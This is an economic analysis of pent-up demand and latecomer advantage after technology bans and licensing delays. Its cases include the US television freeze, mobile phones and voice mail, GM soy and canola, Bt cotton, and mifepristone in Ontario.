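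Shorter lags don't mean that late starters adopt faster once a technology has arrived, and Comin and Mestieri's results give some reason to doubt that they do. They initially assumed that a technology's diffusion curve has the same shape in every country. When they relaxed this assumption, they couldn't reject a common shape for 94% of country-technology pairs. In these data, a late country's curve looks much like an early country's, but shifted later and often lower. This evidence is weaker than the 94% figure may suggest, because tests on short or noisy series often miss real differences.

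Comin and Mestieri's findings may conflict with Perkins and Neumayer's because they measured different things. Perkins and Neumayer tracked the replacement of old equipment, which ends near 100% everywhere and which a country with few telephones or steelworks can finish quickly. Comin and Mestieri tracked the total amount of a technology in use, which has no such endpoint.

### Faster growth to a lower ceiling

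Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, compared how nine energy technologies, including refineries, nuclear plants, jet aircraft and cars, spread in the core region, where each first went on sale, and in regions that adopted it later. Growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling generally took less time in the later regions, which Wilson attributes to knowledge passed on from earlier users. Later regions also tend to level off at a lower ceiling. Researchers call this combination Schmidt's law, and the spread of cars from the United States to Britain and Japan is an example.

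A lower ceiling can by itself make diffusion look faster, because each region's diffusion time is measured only up to 90% of its own ceiling. On a logistic curve, the fastest yearly growth is about 1.1 times the ceiling divided by the 10%-to-90% time. If a late country has half the pioneer's ceiling and half its 10%-to-90% time, the two countries add the same number of users per head of population each year at their peaks, and the late country finishes sooner only because its ceiling is lower.

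The evidence for lower ceilings is also weaker than the evidence for shorter durations. Wilson fitted S-curves only where growth had covered at least 60% of the distance to the estimated ceiling, which excluded regions where growth was still accelerating, such as the later markets for wind power and energy-saving light bulbs. For refineries and gas power, Wilson used only the first phase of growth, which ended in a plateau after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The sample therefore overrepresents regions that levelled off early, and growth may have resumed after some of the estimated ceilings.

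Even where a country's adoption ceiling really was lower, starting late may not have caused it. A poor or densely populated country might end up with fewer cars no matter how early it started.

### Do these findings apply to bans?

Most of the countries in these studies were late because they were poorer, had fewer skilled workers, traded less or had little use for the technology, not because their governments banned it. Perkins and Neumayer found the latecomer advantage most pronounced in steel. Their explanation is that few developing countries made steel on a large scale in the early years of continuous casting, so they had little reason to buy the equipment until they expanded their steel industries. The advantage therefore didn't come from buyers who had wanted the equipment earlier but couldn't get it.

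Old equipment also makes the comparison with bans harder. On average, developing countries began continuous casting 12.4 years after rich ones, and their steel industries were typically about a ninth of the size. By Perkins and Neumayer's coefficients, the later start multiplied the yearly chance of finishing by about 5.3 and the smaller industry by about 3.6, although lower incomes reduced it. A rich country that starts late because of a ban would benefit from the later start but not from a small industry. Its companies would probably have kept buying the old equipment during the ban and would be reluctant to scrap it.

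The studies also weren't designed to detect pent-up demand, which mostly affects the first years after a barrier falls. Both telephone studies, for example, measured how long a country took to reach nearly full adoption. If buyers rushed in at first but the last tenth of users took decades to follow, the country would look slow.

To separate pent-up demand from latecomer advantage, researchers could add the length of any ban to the hazard model:

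ρ(t) = ρ₀(t) · e^(β₁·start year + β₂·old equipment + β₃·length of ban + …).

Among countries that started in the same year, β₃ would show whether the technology spread faster where a ban had caused the delay. The standard Cox model assumes that each effect stays constant over time, so the researchers would have to let β₃ vary to detect a temporary speed-up. They would also have to record when each country reached early milestones, such as adoption by 10% and 30% of possible users.

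Sales data alone wouldn't be enough, because in the waiting-list model slow delivery can hide a long queue. The study would also need supply figures and evidence of demand during the ban, such as surveys or applications. The sample would also be a problem, since Dekimpe and colleagues began with 162 countries and had only ten gradual adopters that finished, and far fewer than 162 countries have banned any one technology.

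The reason for the ban also matters, because governments may be readier to ban a product that few of their citizens want. Slow adoption afterwards would then reflect weak demand that existed all along. The most informative cases are delays whose length had little to do with local demand, such as when a regulator stopped issuing licences for technical reasons.

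## Television and mobile phones after licensing delays

In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped approving new television stations. Television had only 12 channels, and nearby stations on the same channel interfered with one another, so the FCC wanted time to plan a better way to share the channels among cities. Stations that already had permits could still open, but cities without a permitted station had to wait until 1952. The FCC later delayed mobile phones and voice mail while it debated who should sell them.

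### The television freeze

During the licensing freeze, television was available in 63 metropolitan areas and within range of nearly three fifths of the population (Bogart, 1956, *The Age of Television*). The freeze ended in April 1952 (Gentzkow, 2006, *Television and Voter Turnout*), and the first new station, Denver's KFEL-TV, went on the air that July (*Television Digest*, 1953).

The barrier to new television stations fell slowly. The United States had 108 stations in January 1952, only 120 a year later and 309 the year after that. When the FCC ended its licensing freeze, it also added 70 channels to the original 12, so some cities may have received stations that would not have been possible with the old channels alone.

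Denver had buyers waiting when television arrived. TIME's *Dumping in Denver* describes how KFEL-TV started broadcasting a week after it got its temporary permit, months earlier than expected. Dealers trucked in sets from Los Angeles and Chicago, vacant shops became television stores, and a funeral home took orders. Some of the sets were so poor that they wouldn't sell elsewhere, and manufacturers urged people to wait for the 1953 models. Bogart reports that in many cities people bought sets even before the local station opened. The sets were useless until then, so these buyers had decided to buy during the licensing freeze.

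Testing whether the later cities also adopted faster over the following years requires comparing ownership the same number of years after each city's first station opened. Data on individual cities are scarce, but Omaha and Portland, Oregon, allow a rough comparison. Omaha's first stations opened in 1949, according to Nebraska Studies' *Early TV*. Portland still had no station when Denver's opened. In January 1955 newspapers in 20 cities surveyed local households, and Television Digest (1955) printed the results.

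| City and date | First local station | Years since it opened | Households with a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, late 1951 | 1949 | 2 to 3 | 49% |
| Omaha, January 1955 | 1949 | 5 to 6 | 89% |
| Portland, January 1955 | after July 1952 | less than 2½ | 65% |

Television ownership was much higher in Portland than it had been in Omaha at a similar stage. If ownership in Omaha grew steadily between the two dates, it passed 65% around the start of 1953, which put Portland about two years behind. Portland had started roughly three years later, so it had made up about a third of the delay.

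That estimate is probably too high. The 1951 figure for Omaha covers every family within range of its stations, including farm families, who were slower to buy televisions. Ownership in the city itself was probably above 49%, in which case Omaha reached 65% sooner and Portland was further behind. The comparison also covers only two cities, which is a very small sample.

National data suggest the same. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) compares ownership across all American television markets. In 1950, fewer than 1% of households owned a set in markets that had no station yet, so almost no one there was already using television. By 1960, the gap between early and late markets had largely disappeared. This alone is weak evidence of faster adoption, because late markets would have closed most of the gap by then even if they had adopted at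 the same pace as early ones.

Gentzkow found that television ownership in many markets took about five years to go from zero to 70%. At that pace, a market that opened in 1953 would still have been far behind the early markets in 1955. But Gentzkow and Shapiro found that, allowing for differences in population and income, the late markets had largely caught up soon after 1954. They must therefore have adopted television faster after it arrived than the early markets had.

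Wealth doesn't explain the difference, because richer families bought sets sooner and the markets that got television before 1952 had on average 24% more income per head than the later ones. The early markets also had on average five times the population. The FCC handled applications from larger markets first, and companies preferred to build stations there, so many small cities would have opened late even without the freeze. The freeze therefore caused only part of their lag.

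### Waiting buyers or a better product?

Bogart argues that the later cities skipped the slow early stage of growth. Films, newspapers, magazines and radio had already made television familiar to people who had never seen it. Mass production had also lowered the price of a set, programmes had improved, and cables had begun to carry network shows to local stations. Most of these advantages came from starting late, and would have helped any city that started in 1952, whatever the reason for its late start.

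Canada offers a partial check, since its television service began only in September 1952. According to Dickens (2024), 75% of Canadians lived in range of a signal within two years because a rule allowing only one station in each market encouraged companies to build in new places. This shows how fast a late starter can build a network, but not how fast households bought sets. The scramble in Denver suggests that waiting buyers mattered in the first weeks. Lower prices and better programmes probably mattered more in later years, although no study has separated their effect from that of waiting buyers.

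An earlier ban on new television stations ended very differently. The FCC first allowed commercial television broadcasting in July 1941, and by the end of that year Americans owned about 10,000 sets, half of them in New York. The government then banned new stations to save materials for the war. When the war ended, households had savings and electronics factories had spare capacity, yet television spread slowly at first. Manufacturers made 6,500 sets in 1946 and 179,000 in 1947. In January 1948, more than two years after the war, the country had 102,000 sets.

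Supply was part of the reason. Bogart notes that production restarted slowly and few cities had a station. But demand was probably weaker too. In 1945 hardly anyone outside New York had watched television, whereas by 1952 about 16 million American homes had a set. The wartime ban stopped television almost everywhere, but the freeze let it keep growing in some cities. People in the frozen cities heard about television from relatives, magazines and film stars, and an industry elsewhere was ready to supply them. This fits the waiting-list models, in which few people join a queue for a product that nobody around them owns.

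### Mobile phones in the United States

The FCC took much longer to license mobile phones. According to Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but service began only in late 1983, in Chicago. The telephone company AT&T, which had invented the system, argued that each city should have a single provider. Its rivals wanted the FCC to keep AT&T out, because mobile phones might one day compete with its local telephone monopoly. The FCC changed its mind more than once before settling on two providers in each city. Hausman puts the delay at seven to ten years and thinks it would have lasted longer if other countries hadn't started first.

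Hausman estimated the cost of delay from consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay for a product and what they paid. Keeping a product off the market has the same effect as pricing it so high that nobody buys it. The loss from a delay is the surplus buyers would have gained if the price had fallen from that level to the market price.

To calculate it, he needed to know how strongly demand responds to price. He used data on prices and subscribers in the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993 and estimated a price elasticity of −0.51, which means that a 10% higher price reduces the number of subscribers by about 5%. If the demand curve is a straight line, the surplus is

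spending / (2 × 0.51).

Americans spent about $24 billion a year on mobile service, so the surplus is also about $24 billion a year. Hausman treats this as a lower bound. With a curved demand line, on which some customers would pay very high prices, he gets $49.8 billion a year, with a standard error of $22.6 billion. The data are therefore consistent with a surplus of about $5 billion to $94 billion a year.

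He then asked what Americans lost in 1983 alone, supposing that mobile phones had already been on sale for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher than in 1994 | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and half the demand | $16.7 billion |

Hausman describes the second case as a doubling of the price, so his exact assumption is unclear. He estimates that the whole delay cost close to $100 billion.

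The first two cases in the estimate rest on a strong assumption that, apart from the effect of a higher price, the market would have grown about as much in the ten years from 1973 as it did in the ten years from 1983. But part of the later growth came from cheaper and better microchips, which a network in the 1970s wouldn't have had. The third case allows for this by halving demand, and even half may be too high. Around the time the service started, AT&T predicted about one million American subscribers by 1999, though there were 42 million by the end of 1996. With such low expectations, it might not have built many networks in the 1970s even with a licence.

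It is also hard to find a country to compare with the United States. Arezki, Dequiedt and colleagues (2021), in *Liberalization, Technology Adoption, and Stock Returns*, compiled mobile network launch dates worldwide and listed Sweden's 1981 network as the first, but the Japanese telephone company NTT had opened one in Tokyo in 1979. The United States was therefore about four years behind Japan. Hausman's delay of seven to ten years implies that an American network could have launched between 1973 and 1976, when no country had one, so nobody can calculate what share of the delay the United States later recovered.

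### Was there a queue for mobile phones?

Hausman's demand estimates suggest that not many Americans had been waiting for mobile phones since the 1970s. If many had been, they should have bought phones soon after 1983, and growth should then have slowed. The estimates include a separate term for each year, which captures changes in demand not explained by price, income or population. These terms imply that demand at a constant price more than tripled between 1989 and 1993, growing by 29% to 49% a year.

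Falling prices can't account for most of the growth, because with an elasticity of −0.51, even halving the price would have raised the number of subscribers by only about 42%. Growth was still strong six to ten years after launch, so it looks less like pent-up demand than the ordinary spread of a new product, as people saw others use mobile phones and coverage improved.

Limited supply may have hidden some early demand, as it did with Israeli telephones. The FCC gave mobile companies little radio spectrum, and networks in New York and Los Angeles ran short of capacity in the late 1980s, but a shortage in two cities is unlikely to explain ten years of rapid growth across the country. The mobile phone delay was probably closer to a parallel shift than the television freeze was, because few Americans had used a mobile phone before 1983 and no neighbouring city had a network where they could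 see one in use.

### When a substitute grows up during the delay

Voice mail was delayed for less time but faced more competition. In 1981 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to offer it as part of ordinary telephone service. The FCC refused because it feared AT&T would use its telephone monopoly to subsidise the new service. A court then broke up AT&T and barred the resulting local companies from selling voice mail. The restrictions ended in 1988, and the companies launched the service in 1990. Hausman estimates that they would otherwise have launched it five to seven years earlier.

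In the meantime, households could buy answering machines to receive messages. Hausman assumes that these machines offered weaker competition to voice mail in the early 1980s, and their price was still falling in the early 1990s. Local telephone companies still had 16 million voice mail customers by 1996, so answering machines did not eliminate demand for the service.

Voice mail seems to have been less valuable than mobile phones, relative to what customers paid. A 10% higher price reduced demand for voice mail by about 14%, compared with 5% for mobile phones, which Hausman says had few substitutes. The surplus from voice mail was about $1.27 billion a year, roughly equal to what customers paid for it, while the higher of his estimates for mobile phones is about twice what customers paid.

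A substitute therefore reduces what people lose during a delay, but it also leaves fewer of them waiting when the barrier falls. How many of the others later switch to the new product depends largely on how long the substitute lasts. The owner of an answering machine can switch to voice mail when the machine breaks, so the loss of customers is less permanent than in the model by Ho and colleagues, where customers who leave the queue never return. The loss should last longer where people have built habits, skills or a large collection of other products around the substitute. Hausman's data can't show how many answering machine owners never switched, or therefore whether voice mail ended up with fewer users than it would otherwise have had.

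### Countries that opened their telephone markets

In many countries the barrier to mobile phones was a monopoly. From the 1980s, and especially in the 1990s, governments passed laws that let new companies compete with the existing telephone operator. Arezki and colleagues studied what happened next in 198 countries, using the launch dates of each mobile standard from the first generation (1G) to the fifth (5G).

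The ranking at each point in time put countries that had launched the newest standard first, in order of launch. Countries that had reached only the previous standard came next, and so on. A country could therefore climb many places at once by launching the newest standard, even if it had been late with every earlier one.

Most countries rose sharply in the ranking after they opened their markets, then gradually fell back. Pakistan, Romania, Tunisia and Turkey followed this pattern, while Latvia started late and kept improving. We would expect the initial jump if companies had been waiting for permission to build networks. The jump also reflects a latecomer advantage, because a country that opened its market in the 1990s could buy the current technology without paying for the older one first.

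The ranking covers only network launches, so a country can do well with a network in its capital and few users. It is also relative, so a country can fall without slowing down if others speed up. Many countries did speed up. First-generation mobile networks took 14 years to reach 50 countries, while fourth-generation networks took six years to reach more than 100.

Mobile phones kept spreading faster in countries that combined competition with an independent telephone regulator. Where the regulator wasn't independent, the former monopoly may have found it easier to obstruct its rivals, for instance by delaying the release of spectrum for the next standard. Each new generation of mobile technology needs new licences, so a government that has licensed one generation can still delay the next.

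## Genetically modified crops after bans

Governments and industry bodies count the hectares that farmers plant each year, so the spread of a new seed is easier to follow than the spread of phones or television sets. Genetically modified (GM) crops are especially useful for studying bans because different places allowed much the same seed at very different times. Most GM crops are herbicide-tolerant, so farmers can spray a whole field with a weedkiller such as glyphosate (sold as Roundup) without harming the crop. Others produce a toxin that kills insects.

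The records usually give the share of a crop's area sown with GM seed, not the share of farmers who use it. If a farmer sows GM seed in one field and ordinary seed in another of the same size, half of that land counts as adoption.

### Smuggled soy in Brazil

Argentine farmers planted under 1% of their soy area with herbicide-tolerant seed in 1996/97 and over 90% in 2000/01. Court battles kept the same seed illegal in Brazil, but from the late 1990s farmers in the south planted it anyway, using seed smuggled from Argentina. The government allowed the crop through temporary measures from 2003, and Congress passed a permanent law in March 2005.

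Many Brazilian farmers already grew GM soy before the new law. Silva (2005), in the *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report* for the US Department of Agriculture, put the GM share of Brazil's soy area at 15–20% in 2004/05 and about 40% the next season, the first under the law. A chart of legal planting that started in 2005 would show a rise from nothing to 40% in one season, but nearly half of that rise was soy that farmers had been growing before. Unlicensed ride services also create use that legal records miss.

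Growth then slowed. GM seed covered 50.6% of Brazil's soy area in 2008/09, only about ten percentage points more than three years earlier. But by 2017 the average GM share across Brazil's soybeans, maize and canola was 94%, according to the *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium* (Anderson, 2019).

Argentina must have passed 50% in about 1999, so Brazil reached that level roughly nine years later. Silva reports that the seed industry negotiated with the government for seven years before winning approval. If the ban lasted seven years, Brazil recovered none of the delay and fell about two more years behind. Counting from 2005, however, Brazil reached 50% within about three years, much as Argentina had, so it might seem to have simply adopted the crop late and at the usual speed.

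### Not enough seed

Legal GM seed was in short supply, but demand doesn't seem to have been a problem, since farmers had been breaking the law to get the seed. Silva reports that it cut the cost of growing soy by about 20%. Brazil's seed producers expected to have 4.5 million bags for 2005/06, enough for about 30% of the soy area. Drought had already cut seed production, and Silva cites another forecast of only 3.5 million bags, which would cover about 23% at the same sowing rate. Silva still expected GM soy to cover 40–45% of the area.

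If these estimates are right, at least a quarter of the GM soy in the first fully legal season grew from seed that didn't come from legal suppliers. Farmers can save part of a soy harvest and sow it the following year, so illegal growers had already built up a supply of seed. Without that seed, Brazil's first legal season would have been much closer to the slow openings in the waiting-list models, where suppliers can serve only part of the queue.

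The shortage of legal seed also varied by region. Argentine seed grew well in southern Brazil but was less suited to the main farming areas of the centre-west, which are warmer and more humid. Brazil had approved 38 GM soy varieties by 2005, but plant breeders had only recently begun work on varieties for those areas, and the first were at least a year from launch. Many southern farmers had ignored the ban, but it left farmers in the centre-west without a suitable product, partly because companies had little reason to develop varieties that nobody could legally sell.

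Legalisation also made the technology more expensive for some growers. Monsanto, which had developed the herbicide-tolerant soy, collected a fee when farmers delivered a harvest grown from seed on which they hadn't paid royalties. In 2004/05 it took 1% of the price from farmers who declared their soy as GM and 3% from those who didn't. The rate for declared soy rose to 2% the following season. These fees were probably too small to outweigh a 20% cost saving, but a smuggled product can be cheaper than its legal successor, which gives people who use it secretly a reason to keep doing so.

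The change in the law didn't make every GM crop available at once. Regulators approved insect-resistant cotton in March 2005, but the seed still needed field studies and registration, which could take two years. Traders expected farmers to plant illegal GM cotton on as much as 30% of the cotton area in the meantime. In May, the biosafety commission, which approves GM crops, suspended its work because the new law had abolished the rules it operated under.

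### Canola in Australia

Canola is an oilseed crop grown for cooking oil, animal feed and biodiesel. Australia's national regulator approved two herbicide-tolerant GM varieties in 2003, but the main canola-growing states banned them. The states were worried about losing export markets, not about safety, which was the national regulator's responsibility. New South Wales and Victoria lifted their bans in 2008, Western Australia in 2010 and most of South Australia in late 2020, in time for the 2021 season. The *Snapshot of Genetically Modified (GM) Canola in Australia* from the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator lists these dates.

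These bans are closer than most to an ideal test, in which the length of the delay has little to do with local demand. The states were concerned about buyers in Europe and Japan, and political decisions set the end dates. In 2008, South Australia's government rejected its advisory committee's recommendation to lift the ban in most of the state, and a later extension would have kept the ban until 2025. The ban ended early because a new government came to power.

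Canada is the obvious comparison because farmers there started planting GM canola without restriction in 1997. The Canadian figures come from Biden (2016), *Comparing the Adoption of Genetically Modified Canola in Canada and Australia*. The Australian state figures come from *GM canola growth in Australia*, a fact sheet based on data from Monsanto and the Australian Oilseeds Federation, an industry body. The table counts from the first season of unrestricted planting and shows the share of the canola area sown with GM seed.

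| Season | Canada (from 1997) | New South Wales (from 2009) | Victoria (from 2009) | Western Australia (from 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 53% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| 4 | 55% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 61% | 5% | 5% | 21% |
| 6 | 64% | 9% | 9% | 30% |

The GM share of canola began at about the same level in the Australian states as in Canada, but in the second season it nearly tripled in Canada and hardly moved in Australia. In Victoria it fell sharply. Farmers there planted 39,400 hectares of GM canola in 2010 and 19,000 in 2012, even though farmers across the country were planting more canola overall. A rush by farmers who had been waiting might explain a peak followed by a fall, but a peak of 16% is small. Western Australia was the only state where the share grew every year.

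GM varieties made up about 46% of Australia's canola production in 2024, according to the OGTR. Canada had passed that level by 1999. Australia began unrestricted planting about 12 years after Canada, but by 2024 its GM share was about 25 years behind Canada's.

### South Australia's first season

South Australia was the state most likely to adopt GM canola quickly. Its farmers had waited longest, neighbouring states had grown the crop for more than a decade, and seed companies had developed better varieties in the meantime. The Parliament of South Australia's *Genetically Modified Crops* (2022) records the primary industries minister's estimate of 25,000 hectares for the first GM canola crop. The *South Australian Crop and Pasture Report* (2024), from the state's agriculture department, PIRSA, puts the total canola area that season at 224,700 hectares, so GM seed covered about 11%.

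That is within the range of the first seasons elsewhere, which were 6% in New South Wales, 10% in Western Australia and 13% in Victoria. Waiting more than ten years longer does not seem to have increased initial demand. South Australia also started well below the national level, as GM varieties covered an estimated 27% of Australia's canola that year, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Australian canola production makes huge jump*.

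Many South Australian farmers were still deciding whether they wanted the crop. The Australian Oilseeds Federation's *AOF Crop Report Oct 2021* (2021) reports that growers planted most of it to see how it performed against other varieties. A dry start to the season kept weeds down, so herbicide tolerance was less useful than usual. Most farmers didn't know the technology and wanted to see it in local trials or on a neighbour's farm first, according to *Popularity of GM varieties difficult to gauge* in the rural newspaper Stock Journal. This fits the epidemic models of adoption, although the example of farms in neighbouring Victoria apparently wasn't enough, perhaps because soils, rainfall and weeds differ between districts.

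The minister also said that farmers who had tried the crop planned to plant more in 2022 and that others intended to start, so South Australia may still catch up. But the low share in the first season shows that very few farmers had been waiting for the law to change so they could switch most of their canola at once.

### Why Australian farmers held back

Opinion polls during a ban can greatly overstate pent-up demand, because growers who think a crop should be legal may have no plans to plant it. According to Biden, surveys by the farm research organisation Kondinin Group during Western Australia's ban found that 19% of growers supported the adoption of GM crops in 2002 and 45% opposed it. By 2009, 51% were in favour and 24% against. Yet GM seed covered only 10% of the state's canola in 2010 and 14% three years later.

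Anderson, an economist whom the South Australian government commissioned to review its ban, describes a better source. The Grains Research and Development Corporation, which funds farm research, surveyed 1,348 growers in New South Wales and Victoria between 2008 and 2010. The survey included both farmers who planted GM canola and farmers who didn't. Some of their reasons for holding back were problems that any new product has at launch:

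- In 2008, 36% said that too few suitable GM varieties were available. By 2010 the number of varieties had grown from four to ten, and only 18% still said so.
- The share who wanted to see other growers' results first fell from 26% to 5%.
- The share who had no access to a seller fell from 25% to 4%.

GM canola's share fell in both states over the two years after 2010, which suggests that these were not the main obstacles. Farmers had other reasons not to grow it. GM canola sold for less than ordinary canola, and farmers had to pay a technology fee, which rose from 13% of their variable weed-control costs in 2008 to 20% in 2010. About 15% of respondents worried that relying on one herbicide would breed resistant weeds. Hudson and Richards, who analysed the surveys, concluded that the major barrier was that farmers saw too little economic value in GM canola compared with the alternatives.

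Australian farmers already had good alternatives to GM canola. Since the 1990s they had used ordinary canola varieties that tolerate other herbicides, and many already planted without ploughing. They had less to gain than Canadian farmers, who had made large savings when GM canola helped them give up ploughing. Anderson estimates that in South Australia a switch from the most common variety would have raised earnings by only AU$38 per hectare in 2018, assuming that GM canola yielded 10% more and sold for about 5% less. If it yielded 20% more, the gain would have been AU$113 per hectare. The decision to switch therefore depended heavily on local yields, and switching made more sense in Western Australia, where weeds were a bigger problem.

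The bans may also have strengthened GM canola's competitors. Anderson says breeders developed some of the rival hybrids partly because GM canola was illegal. These hybrids were substitutes, as answering machines were for voice mail, but farmers buy seed every year and can switch back cheaply, so a rival seed keeps its customers only as long as it remains nearly as profitable.

### The price of GM canola

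Campaigners on both sides have used canola prices as evidence. AgroPages quotes Gene Ethics, which campaigns against GM crops, as saying that GM canola in Western Australia had sold for AU$105 per tonne less than other canola in the previous week. Anderson found that the difference at the state's Kwinana port averaged AU$32 per tonne, or 6%, over seven seasons to 2017/18. One week's price can be far from the average, so Anderson's figure is the better guide to what farmers could expect.

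A lower price hasn't stopped GM canola from spreading. In June 2025 Bayer (2025), which sells GM seed, reported that GM canola was selling for a steady AU$80 per tonne less than non-GM canola, or roughly 9% to 10% below port prices of around AU$835 to AU$875. That discount was larger than in the previous decade, yet GM varieties had by then taken nearly half the market. Newer varieties have probably made up for some of the lower price. The OGTR has licensed several since 2014, including types that combine herbicide tolerance with a hybrid breeding system. Larger harvests of GM canola may also have pushed its price down.

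### The estimated cost of the Australian bans

Biden, Stuart Smyth and David Hudson estimated in 2018 that the bans had cost Australian canola farmers AU$485.6 million between 2004 and 2014. A later opinion article by Smyth and colleagues, described in Scimex's *Red-tape delays on GM crops cost Australia dearly*, cites the delay as an example of harmful regulation. Smyth, a Canadian researcher, openly argues for removing barriers to GM crops, including in a 2016 post about the canola study on the blog SAIFood.

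In the thesis on which the study is based, Biden smoothed the pattern of GM canola adoption by new growers in Canada into an S-curve and lowered the ceiling to 80%, because Australia already had good herbicide-tolerant varieties. The resulting curve rises from 2.3% of the canola area in 2004/05 to 59% in 2014/15, compared with 84% in Canada at the same stage. The difference between this curve and actual planting is 3.9 million hectares in the three states that later lifted their bans, or 4.6 million including South Australia. Biden then multiplied this area by the estimated benefit per hectare.

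Australia's later record doesn't support the assumed curve. Planting kept up with the curve for the first few seasons after the bans ended. In the third season, GM canola covered 9.6% of the area in the three states, compared with 6.5% on the curve. But the curve passes 46% between its ninth and tenth seasons, and Australia didn't reach that level until 2024, its seventeenth season.

The estimated loss is smaller if we assume that the three states would have started in 2004 and followed the path they actually took after lifting their bans. Biden's figures cover the first seven seasons of that path. For the remaining four, a share of 20% is reasonable, since Anderson says GM canola averaged no more than that across the three states. On these assumptions, the bans prevented the planting of about 1.2 million hectares of GM canola, not 3.9 million. At the same benefit per hectare, the loss falls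 from AU$485.6 million to roughly AU$150 million.

The estimated benefit per hectare may also be too high. Biden assumes that GM and ordinary canola sell for the same price, because Canadian and Australian canola fetched similar prices in Japan. Anderson's figures show a discount for GM canola in Western Australia in every period he summarises, and they suggest that Australian canola exports, presumably not GM, sold for 4% more than Canadian ones. The 80% ceiling comes partly from a 2007 forecast by the consultancy ACIL Tasman that Australian farmers would reach 80% within eight years. Anderson calls the forecast's key assumptions rather optimistic.

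One good argument in Biden's favour is that the path Australia took after 2008 may be a result of the bans, if they led breeders to improve rival varieties and discouraged companies from adapting GM canola to Australian conditions. Without the bans, farmers might have adopted GM canola sooner and in larger numbers, and the loss would be larger than AU$150 million. However, Australian farmers already had herbicide-tolerant varieties and low-tillage methods before the bans began, so these effects probably explain only part of the gap with Canada.

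### Cotton in India and Australia

Insect-resistant (Bt) cotton spread much faster than GM canola did in Australia. It contains a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to some caterpillars. India approved Bt cotton in 2002, six years after Australia did, and within six years Indian farmers had planted it on 75% of their cotton area, according to Anderson. The share has been above 90% since 2012, when nearly all Australian cotton was also GM.

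Both countries were near maximum adoption by then, so the small gap between them is weak evidence of how much of its six-year delay India had made up. India took ten years to pass 90%, and Anderson says American farmers approached 90% with several GM crops in 10 to 15 years. India adopted Bt cotton about as quickly as an early starter might have, or slightly faster. The steady rise over six years looks more like ordinary rapid diffusion than purchases by farmers who had been waiting for the ban to end.

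Profit is the most likely reason that cotton did so well. Yields rose by 37% in India, according to research that Biden cites, and Anderson reports that farmers' incomes at least doubled while their pesticide use almost halved. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches found that American farmers adopted hybrid maize faster where it raised their profits more. The same contrast appears within Australia. Paul, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) say in *Cultivating innovation* that GM cotton dealt with insects that threatened the whole industry, while fees, the cost of keeping GM grain separate and the higher price of ordinary canola weakened the case for GM canola. They work for the national science agency CSIRO, which developed Australia's first GM cotton varieties and so has an interest in their reputation, but planting records support them on this point.

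*Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* argues that bans on GM crops fail because farmers hear about results elsewhere and demand access. This fits Brazil, where farmers smuggled soy seed and traders expected illegal cotton. It fits Australia less well. Inspectors found traces of GM canola in a shipment from Victoria in 2005, but these probably came from old trial sites rather than secret planting. Canola farmers there had less reason to break the law, and less reason to adopt the crop quickly when the bans ended. Illegal use is hard to count, but it may be a better sign of pent-up demand than an opinion poll, because people who break a ban take a real risk to get the product.

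## Medicines after late approval or lifted restrictions

Brazilian farmers could plant a banned seed on their own, but patients rarely have that choice with a medicine. A regulator has to license it, a doctor usually has to prescribe it, and a government or insurer often has to pay for it. Lifting one of these barriers leaves the others in place. Prescription and vaccination records from several countries show that the change in use afterwards ranged from a very fast rise to almost none.

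### Late launches across countries

Drug companies rarely launch a new medicine everywhere at once. In *Diffusion of New Pharmaceutical Drugs in Developing and Developed Nations*, Desiraju, Nair and Chintagunta (2004) studied how a new category of prescription drugs spread in 15 countries. They used a logistic curve and estimated its ceiling and growth rate for each country. Each country supplied only a few observations, so they used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that the countries are partly alike and uses data from all 15 to estimate each one's curve.

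Rich countries that started late adopted the drugs faster than rich countries that started early. Developing countries that started late did not adopt them faster than other developing countries. As a group, developing countries adopted the drugs more slowly than rich ones and reached lower maximum levels of use. Adoption was faster where health spending per person was higher, especially in rich countries, and slower where prices were higher. The latecomer advantage in medicines therefore seems to depend on resources such as doctors, clinics and budgets.

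These delays were of all kinds, and companies probably caused many of them by launching first where they expected the best sales. A country that got a drug late may therefore have been a poor market from the start.

A medicine approved late also arrives with more evidence. Trials before a drug's first approval are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, which emerge only when many patients take it. Doctors in a country that approves the drug later can read about years of use abroad, and their regulator can write looser rules. This evidence should speed up adoption unless it is bad news, which should slow it. Adoption may also be slower if rival treatments have appeared in the meantime.

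### Mifepristone in Canada

Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, misoprostol, ends an early pregnancy without surgery. It went on sale in Canada in January 2017, about 16 years after the United States approved it and more than 25 years after France did. At first, according to Healio's *Abortion complications did not increase after Canada removed mifepristone restrictions* (2021), only specially trained physicians who had registered with the manufacturer could dispense the drug, and physicians had to watch patients take it. By 7 November 2017 the regulator had dropped these rules, so any physician or nurse practitioner could prescribe mifepristone and any pharmacist could dispense it.

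Schummers and colleagues used health records to follow every Ontario resident who had an abortion between 2012 and early 2020, according to Healio.

| Period | Status of mifepristone in Ontario | Share of abortions that used medication |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | Not on sale | 2.2% |
| January to early November 2017 | On sale with special rules | 8.3% |
| November 2017 to March 2020 | Ordinary prescription drug | 31.4% |

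Two years after ordinary prescribing began, Ontario's share was above one third. In the United States, which kept its limits on prescribing and dispensing, the share was 5.2% two years after launch and 39.0% after 17 years. If the American share grew steadily between those dates, it passed one third around the start of 2015. Ontario passed that level by late 2019, so it was no more than about five years behind. By this rough calculation, it had made up about 70% of its 16-year delay. But the American restrictions had slowed growth there, which made the gap easier to close.

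Pent-up demand can't explain the rise in mifepristone use in Ontario. A woman who wanted an abortion in 2010 had surgery, used a less effective drug or continued the pregnancy, so she wasn't still waiting in 2017. The abortion rate changed little, from 11.9 to 11.3 per thousand women aged 15 to 49, although it fell more slowly than the earlier trend predicted. Most of the new users would otherwise have had surgery.

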